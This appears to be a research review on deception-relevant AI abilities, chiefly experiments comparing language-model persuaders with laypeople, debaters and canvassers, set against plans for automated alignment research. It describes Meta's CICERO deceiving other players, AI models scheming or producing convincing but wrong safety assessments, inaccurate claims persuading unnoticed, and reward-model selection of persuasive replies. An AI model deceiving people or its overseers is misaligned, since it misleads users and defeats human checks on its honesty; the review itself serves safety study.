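# Deception-relevant skills in which AI already matches or exceeds humans

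## What deceiving someone involves, and how AI is compared with people

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some outcome. It requires working out what another person believes, knowing what people care about, inventing things that sound true, and changing minds. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of human writing to predict and produce text. Researchers have begun to compare them with people on each of these abilities, and on some the models already do as well or better. These abilities are separate from general capability, which means performance across the whole range of intellectual work that people do. An AI might therefore become good enough to deceive people while it is still worse than them at most other things, which matters for a well-known plan for making AI safe.

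### A plan that depends on honest AI

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Nobody yet has a dependable way to do this for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than its makers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed first building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, later explained in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, but need a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. Leike expects them to be able to read and understand what such a model is doing, since the work is in their own field. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets the required ability at or above that of top human experts. Redwood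 Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which a first AI, Agent 0, works with human researchers to gather evidence that its more capable successor, Agent 1, is safe. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on, with people doing less of the research at each step. The plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

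In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten measurable faults in a model, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

The phrase "human-level" is a problem because an AI could match people at deceiving but lag behind them at other skills. Its overseers, the people responsible for checking its work and conduct, might then understand every experiment it ran and still misjudge its honesty, since people are poor at spotting lies. But overseers need not take an AI's word for anything. OpenAI's plan included automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and it proposed training misaligned models on purpose to see whether the checks would catch them. How much this helps depends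 on how good the checks are. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that even an AI that is not scheming could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, because human judgement is unreliable on many of the tasks involved. If they are right, the plan needs much more than honest AI.

People inside the AI companies expect AI to be able to deceive people eventually. According to Novara Media (2026), one researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". It is harder to judge whether an AI that is not yet smarter than people overall could do the same.

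### Lying, deception and honest error

Philosophers have mostly approached the subject through lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it is true. A sincere mistake is therefore not a lie, as when a politician wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The lie also doesn't have to succeed, so a child who knows they have homework but denies it has lied even if nobody believes them.

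People can also deceive without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter.

Lying depends on the speaker's state of mind, whereas deception requires that the listener actually form a false belief. Counting an AI's false sentences would not measure its deceptiveness, because the count would miss every palter, which misleads with true statements, and would include many plain mistakes. For example, a language model without access to the right references may produce titles of papers that don't exist, which researchers call hallucination. The reader ends up with a false belief, but the error is honest in the limited sense that it comes only from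 the model's inaccuracy and serves no aim.

The philosophers' definition is hard to apply to AI because it requires a speaker with beliefs and intentions. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review the dispute over whether language models have beliefs. Some scholars think that the models have the right sort of causal connection with the world to count as having them, while others think that they only learn patterns in the form of language. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) avoid this dispute by using a behavioural definition. They define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and they test for it by asking whether a system regularly behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a person.

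Meta's CICERO shows how an AI's deception can be identified without settling what the AI believes. CICERO was built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a change of plan.

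A behavioural definition can easily become too wide. If any output that leaves a false belief counts as deception, so does hallucination, and Jones and Bergen warn that this loses a useful distinction. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but selectively gives misleading ones when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. An experimenter can test for this by changing the incentives and checking whether the answers change. Chen, Fang and colleagues, in a survey also titled *AI Deception* (2025), offer similar signs that a false signal is strategic rather than a mistake: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what the other party believes and does. Invented references would meet this test if they appeared reliably wherever they won approval, but not if one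 just happened to please a user.

This does not remove mental states entirely, because the survey's formal definition still compares the receiver's belief with that of the signaller, the party that sends the message. The observable signs are more useful than the formal definition. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that falsity is also a problem, since people disagree about what is true and sometimes revise their views.

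Persuasion and manipulation are both broader than deception. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, truthfully or not. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny, and they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate. For example, a salesperson who mentions only the favourable facts is doing a bit of both.

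Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish how often a model uses manipulative techniques from how well it changes minds, and they found that frequency did not consistently predict success. So evidence that an AI can deceive people is only weak evidence that it tends to, and vice versa.

### The parts of a deception

Suppose a contractor renovating a bathroom finds, after the tiles are up, that the waterproof layer behind the shower has torn. Fixing it would mean tearing out a week's work. There is already a faint damp mark near the floor, and the client is coming on Friday.

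The contractor has to judge what the client believes, including whether she has seen the mark or even knows there is a layer behind the tiles. If she suspects nothing, raising the subject would be a mistake. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to predict their behaviour from it.

He also needs to know what she cares about. Perhaps her mother moves in next month, so she worries far more about the finishing date than the price and will welcome an explanation that lets the work finish on time. This takes knowledge of people in general as well as of her.

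Next, he makes up the story that the mark is moisture from fresh grout and will dry within a fortnight. A good falsehood of this kind fits everything the client can see or look up, and sounds like something that happens in bathrooms. She may still doubt it, so he has to persuade her by answering her questions, explaining how grout sets and describing other jobs where the same thing happened. Most of what he says while persuading her may be true.

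By Friday evening the contractor has deceived her once. Then the mark doesn't dry, and a plumber visits and offers an opinion. To keep her deceived, the contractor must remember what he said, keep his invoices and photographs consistent with it, and anticipate who else might look behind the tiles. Chen, Fang and colleagues call deception sustained when a sequence of signals keeps someone's beliefs away from the truth over time, to the signaller's advantage.

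The example yields four skills (theory of mind, knowledge of people, the production of believable falsehoods, and persuasion) and one further requirement, keeping the deception going. The research literature divides the skills in much the same way. Jones and Bergen's reasons why language models might persuade or mislead well include theory of mind, a far wider range of knowledge than any one person has, and the ability to fit a message to its recipient. Chen, Fang and colleagues give a longer list, grouped under perceiving, planning and performing, which adds a system's knowledge of its own abilities and circumstances, long-term planning, and the use of tools. These additions look closer to general capability than to social skill, and it is an open question whether an AI could deceive people effectively without them.

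The skills overlap. The grout story, for example, is believable partly because it suits this client. Testing each skill separately is a simplification, and a system that did well on every test might still combine the skills badly.

### How a comparison with people works

Calling an AI "human-level" at a task means little without knowing which people it was compared with, what they were asked to do, and under what conditions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes contradictory headlines about AI and people partly to the lack of this information. It lists common faults in the comparisons: small or convenient samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *HumanVQA* (2026), an audit of 101 reports on tests in which AI answers questions about images, found that 52 reported no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 stated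 a time limit for the people tested.

A human baseline is the group of people with whom researchers compare an AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. Researchers can then report what percentage of those people the AI outperforms. This baseline suits general comparisons between AI and people, but it may be too low a standard for deception, because people who deceive others for a living are probably better at it than the average adult.

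*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used five baselines of increasing skill or preparation. Each persuader held typed conversations with members of the public and tried to change their opinions on British policy.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None |
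| Selected laypeople, the best of 1,154 tournament entrants | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 more per conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice, choice of topics |
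| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £10 more per conversation | About 16 paid hours of research, 7 hours of practice, sessions with the AI that had beaten them |

Pay affects how hard human participants try. Someone on a flat fee may type a few lines and wait for the session to end, and outperforming them says little about how an AI compares with a person who is making an effort. Smaller rules can also bias a comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but they acknowledge that it may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

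An experiment also needs a control group, because people's answers can drift between questionnaires even when nobody has argued with them. In this study, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people exposed to the persuader and the control group. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure only what a conversation adds to the effect of the cards. Equally persuasive systems could therefore show a large effect against a neutral chat and a modest one against the cards.

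In an invented example, three groups start with the same average agreement with a policy. Afterwards, the average is 62 among people who talked with an AI, 58 among people who talked with a human persuader, and 50 in the control group. The AI's effect is 12 points and the human's is 8, so the AI has an advantage of 4 points. Whether that advantage can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of participants and the spread of their answers. Parity means performance that is not measurably worse than a stated human baseline on a stated task. Small studies can easily find parity even when the AI is worse, because they often can't detect the difference.

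The averages don't show how many people changed sides or how long the change lasted. An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. Someone who moves 12 points changes sides if they go from 44 to 56, but not if they go from 70 to 82. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore counted switches as well. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. When the team surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

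Attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people signed petitions and gave money after talking with an AI. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite that work as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

Policy questions usually have no correct answer, so a 12-point effect on people's opinions measures persuasion, which is only one part of the deception in the contractor example. To measure deception, an experimenter has to ask about something with a known answer and check whether people end up believing a wrong one.

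## How persuasive AI is compared with human persuaders

Until 2026, experiments that compared AI with human persuaders mostly found them about equal. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI agents as persuasive as humans overall. It dates from 2023 and counts virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors as agents, so very little of its evidence concerns chatbots like today's. Later studies tested language models directly, first with short written messages and then in conversation. The largest recent study found AI more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with, including champion debaters.

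### Parity in the earlier studies

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants. Both wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. In late 2023 the team recruited 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and compared the opinions of those who read the messages with those of a control group.

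GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' when they argued for a proposition, and 2.4 points further when they argued against one. The lead came from right-leaning messages, such as those claiming that elections are rigged. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. All the consultants were Democrats, because conservatives were hard to recruit, and they may have been bad at arguing for positions they rejected. They don't seem to have put in less effort, since their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones. A political party can avoid this weakness by hiring consultants who agree with it, but a deceiver usually can't, because deceiving people usually means arguing for something one knows to be false.

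The comparison included only 18 messages by consultants, three for each position, so one or two unpersuasive ones could account for much of the gap. The researchers also point out that consultants may normally work in groups, spend weeks on their material, and write slogans or speeches rather than short essays.

The team had expected GPT-4 to be more persuasive when it wrote as a partisan Democrat or Republican for readers of the same party. On average it wasn't, perhaps because readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Participants also had trouble recognizing AI writing. About 22% thought that an AI had written what they read, compared with 25% of those who had read only human messages.

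Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for every experiment up to May 2025 that compared language models directly with people. Seven studies met their criteria, providing 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The meta-analysis put the results on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between the AI's and the humans' average results, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers), with a small correction for small samples. A positive g means the AI was more persuasive.

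On average, there was no measurable difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders. The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure, 0.02 would be half a point and the top of the interval would be a little over two points.

But the 12 results behind this average differ a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Five of the comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old models even in 2025. Seven used a single written message, so the AI couldn't answer objections. Two measured how effective readers thought a message was rather than whether it changed their minds.

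Conversation looks like the most important of these factors. When the researchers analysed the type of model, the subject and the format together, AI did about half a standard deviation better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But as the researchers warn, fitting that many factors to 12 results can easily produce patterns from noise. In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is good evidence that early language models had no general advantage over people, but it can't show how a strong model would compare with a skilled human persuader in live conversation.

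### A larger test against better people

Kobi Hackenburg, who had co-led the GPT-4 study, later led that test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The first experiment compared AI with random laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters. In the second, the researchers coached the debaters and handicapped some of the AIs. In the third, they brought in professional canvassers, and in the fourth, they measured donations to charity.

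In the first three experiments, a website randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The persuader argued for one of ten British policies, each worded to include a drawback. One policy was to keep the monarchy despite its cost to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state. Participants answered three questions about the policy before and after the conversation. The two sides took turns writing, and the participant could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person.

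The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers instructed them all to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research. Pay and prizes gave the humans good reason to try hard, but the AI persuaders beat every human group.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 0–100 scale |
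|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, so these leads imply that random laypeople moved them by about 5 points and coached debaters by about 9. Choosing talented people, then training and coaching them, added roughly 4 points over someone picked at random, and the AI was a further 4 points ahead of the coached debaters.

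The canvassers had each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they moved people by only 6.9 points, slightly less than the tournament winners did. Canvassers normally talk to people out loud, so a typed chat may not use much of their skill. The debaters were also outside their usual setting, since they normally try to persuade judges. None of these groups persuades strangers in text for a living, as some salespeople and fraudsters do, and a group that did might come closer to matching the AI.

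Coaching reduced the AI's lead over the debaters by only half a point. The debaters practised against the AI, and they could also review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Before this, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. A few hours of coaching is little compared with their years of debating, and a longer course might help more, but there is no sign here that they were overlooking a simple technique.

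Several checks suggest that AI's lead is not an artefact of the set-up. The statistical analysis accounted for participants' starting opinions and for differences in skill between individual persuaders, so a few unusually weak canvassers could not make canvassers in general look weak. Tiredness doesn't explain the result, because the human persuaders did not get worse as they held more conversations. Around 4–5% of participants dropped out of the first three experiments before giving a final answer, and in the first two they dropped out more often when their partner was human. That could bias the results if, for example, the people who left were the ones most open to persuasion. AI still came out ahead when the researchers recalculated the lead under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts.

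Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reads the meta-analysis and the new experiments as showing that AI first caught up with ordinary persuaders and then overtook the best. This is probably right, but the study designs changed along with the models. The older studies relied heavily on single messages, while the new experiments used only conversations, so some of the rise may come from testing AI in a format that suits it. However, the human persuaders in the new experiments were also much stronger, which makes the rise more impressive.

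### Speed and the number of claims

In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether the AI was more persuasive simply because it wrote more and replied faster. They held some of the AIs to the message length and reply time of the elite debaters, who had averaged about 51 words a message and taken about 92 seconds to reply. Delaying the replies was easy, but controlling their length was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little.

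The researchers solved this by adjusting the instruction every day. Let E be the debaters' average message length, p the share of the planned conversations already completed, and m the model's average message length so far. The next day's target is then:

(E − p × m) / (1 − p)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, which is 45 words. If it averages 45 words over the rest, its final average will be 51.

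Coached debaters tied with this slower, terser AI, so it seems to choose and phrase arguments about as well as champion debaters who have had hours of preparation and coaching. Without those limits, the AI beats them because it can produce far more argument in the same time.

A person who writes 51 words in 92 seconds produces about 33 words a minute, much slower than ordinary speech. The website slowed people down further because human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, whereas in a normal chat people often draft their next message while they wait. Some of the AI's lead is therefore specific to typed conversation under these rules. But much real communication is typed, and an AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to write at human speed.

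The AI used the extra words mostly to make more fact-checkable claims, meaning statements, true or false, that someone could verify or refute. An unrestricted AI made about 37 of them per conversation, or around six per message, while the restricted AI made about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average persuasive effect very well. A line fitted to the group averages accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between them (R² = 0.89). The line uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 6 claims to 12 predicts the same gain as going from 12 to 24.

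The pattern was just as strong among the human groups alone and among the AIs alone. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was about one point, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. On this evidence, AI persuades much as a well-informed person does, but makes more claims.

None of this proves that the claims themselves change people's minds. The website randomly assigned people to a restricted or unrestricted AI, so the restriction must have caused the drop in persuasiveness. But the restriction changed the length of the messages, the wait between them and the number of claims together, and any of these could explain the drop. A long, quick reply may impress people because it looks effortless, even if they absorb few of its facts.

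Participants' ratings of their partners offer a clue. When the AI was restricted, its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while its scores for being enjoyable and for making people feel understood fell by only 6 or 7. The researchers take this as a sign that information matters more than rapport. It is suggestive, but people might also say that they had learned more from a longer message regardless of what was in it. (The restricted AI also seemed more human to them.)

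The R² of 0.89 also calls for caution because it is based on the averages of a small number of groups, and averages usually fit a line much more closely than individual conversations do. The groups also differ in other ways. Champion debaters probably know more facts than random laypeople, but they are also better at organising an argument and answering objections. A cleaner test would have the same AI write messages of the same length at the same speed, but vary the number of claims.

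### Whether people notice inaccurate claims

In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that AI persuasion might not be so worrying if it works through facts. He thinks fact-based persuasion is "good news for human reasonableness", since it means the AI isn't using some sinister magic.

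That reassurance depends on whether people respond to facts or only to statements that sound like facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from every persuader's messages and check them by searching the web. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate. The people listening could hardly tell inaccurate persuaders from accurate ones. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

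The study's most important result for deception is probably that getting things wrong seems to make a persuader hardly any less persuasive in a 14-minute conversation. Stafford may still be right that people are reasonable in the sense that they give weight to evidence, but if they can't tell good evidence from bad, someone can exploit that habit by making the evidence up.

This evidence has limits. The system counted false statements whatever their cause, so it measured inaccuracy rather than lying. Most people also have little reason to check claims when a research website is paying them to chat about the monarchy or the pension age, and they would presumably be more careful if their own money or safety depended on the answer. Human advocates are often selective or misleading too, so the researchers argue that the effect on society depends on whether AI is more or less truthful than the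 persuasion it replaces.

### Donations to charity

Changing someone's answers to a questionnaire is easier than getting them to do something. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

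The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, according to the latest version of the paper, from November 2026. In the original June version, the ratio was slightly under three, as the AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. The exact ratio is much less certain than the finding that the AI raised more, because the June confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any answer.

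Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven fundraising techniques that the researchers asked about, including helping people plan how they would give and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. But the AI's instructions covered only one technique, the use of facts about impact. It may have learned the others from its training, or participants who liked their partner may have given it high marks for everything.

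The experiment's obvious weakness is its small stakes. Participants were deciding what to do with £1 they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's earlier donors to the charity gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper "overstates its own results substantially" for this reason. The criticism is partly fair, because a canvasser's real skill may lie in overcoming people's reluctance to give larger sums, and the experiment gave the canvassers no opportunity to use it. The result still rules out the possibility that the AI was only changing what people said in a survey.

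### How long the effects last

In September 2026, about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third, the researchers invited everyone back for another survey. AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or about 5% of its original size. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

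They had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Still, the fall is too large to dismiss. Most people return roughly to their original views within a year of one conversation with a very persuasive AI. Repeated conversations might sustain or even strengthen the effect, but nobody has yet tested that in this way.

Some beliefs may be easier to change permanently. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, and two months is much shorter than ten months. It also moved people away from false beliefs, and it is unclear whether a change towards false beliefs would also last.

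How much the fading matters depends on the purpose of the persuasion. A political campaign needs its effects to last until election day. A fraudster only needs the victim to believe the story until they hand over the money, and a false safety report only has to be believed until someone approves the system it describes.

### What the comparison leaves out

All the conversations took place in text, between strangers. A person who is physically present can use their voice, face and standing, and the researchers say that humans might do better in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations. Existing evidence supports this idea only modestly. They cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which attentive, non-judgemental listening over video did not increase persuasion.

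Trust between people who know each other may be a bigger omission. A friend or a doctor can be unusually persuasive because of their relationship with the listener, and neither the humans nor the AI in this study had such a relationship. A fair test would compare an AI with someone the listener already trusts. It would also be useful to study people who have used the same AI every day for a year, since they may come to trust it in a similar way.

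The participants were paid volunteers from the research platform Prolific, and the team excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging properly. They therefore gave the persuader 15 minutes of attention, which is hard to get from the public. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. Tadepalli finds no sign of comparable effects in the real world.

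Linch goes further and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Much of the disagreement with the experiments is over what counts as persuasion. Linch's definition includes capturing attention, building relationships, influencing whole populations and even inventing new religions, and Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to contrived experiments. The lower estimate may well be correct for persuasion in that broad sense. But the experiments are much more direct evidence about a single typed conversation with someone who is already listening, and AI outperformed the professionals in them.

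An overseer who reads an AI's reports is already paying attention, so the difficulty of getting people's attention does little to protect them from persuasion. But they may be experts in the subject, they have a reason to be suspicious, and they can check what the AI tells them. No group in the study had all of these advantages, so we can't infer from its 13-point effect how much an AI would persuade someone who did.

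## What makes AI more persuasive, and what weakens it outside experiments

AI is more persuasive than humans largely because it makes more claims in the same time. How many claims a model makes, and how persuasive they are, depends on how its developers trained it and what its operator tells it to do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each of these choices matters.

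The three experiments had 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were about 42,000 individuals. All were British adults. Each participant exchanged typed messages with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. An AI then extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages and rated their accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

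An average conversation moved people by about 9 points on the 0–100 scale. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 |
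| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation, or fitting the message to the person, never added more than one percentage point.

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart, probably of the same size, and the newer one shifted people's opinions 3.5 points more. The researchers would expect a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power, based on the general trend. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. A developer might therefore make a model much more persuasive as a side effect of training it for something else.

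### How a reward model picks a reply

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no measurable difference. Using a reward model, a separate AI that scores possible replies, worked better.

To build it, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It learned to look at a conversation up to a certain point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. In a new conversation, the system then worked as follows:

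1. The persuading model wrote at least 12 different replies to the participant's latest message (20 in the last experiment).
2. The reward model read the conversation so far together with each reply and predicted how persuasive that reply would be.
3. The system sent the reply with the highest score and threw the others away.
4. When the participant answered, the process started again.

The persuading model learns nothing from this. All the improvement comes from selection, so it depends on how much the replies differ and how well the reward model can tell good ones from bad. Suppose the true effects of the replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scores have a correlation of ρ with those true effects. Picking the best-scoring of k replies then gains, on average:

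ρ × σ × m(k)

Here m(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. With invented values of 1 point for σ and 0.3 for ρ, choosing among 12 replies gains about 0.5 points a turn, and choosing among 20 gains only slightly more. If the replies are all alike, σ is close to zero and choosing among them gains almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the method helped commercial models so little because their replies may vary less.

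The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much computing power in training. This bears on whether AI could become good at deceiving people before it is good at everything else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a 2023 post, reproduced by Tadepalli, that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The Llama result fits that prediction, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a much larger one to select its responses.

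### Facts, true and false

For each conversation, the researchers gave the AI one of eight instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods that psychologists favour did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering arguments. People may still use these methods better than AI does. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

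This still doesn't quite prove that the facts are what persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment in which AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it reduced belief by 7.2 points less than usual. When they told it to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, but was not detectably less persuasive. Some factual argument therefore seems necessary, but a large amount may not be. However, the estimates were uncertain by about four points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of persuasiveness.

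A persuader that depends on facts may run short of true ones. Across all the conversations in the 2025 study, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, and 78% otherwise. Its newer post-training had cost it about 13 percentage points of accuracy compared with the older version. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings:

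| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed, in points | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the study, suggests in its summary *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may use up its reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of fabrication. A deceiver also only needs falsehoods to persuade about as well as the truth.

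### Model size and general capability

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, attribute more of AI's persuasiveness to general capability. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people, using seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents.

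In the August experiment, talking with an AI raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement in an earlier study. That study used Claude 3.5 and found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive.

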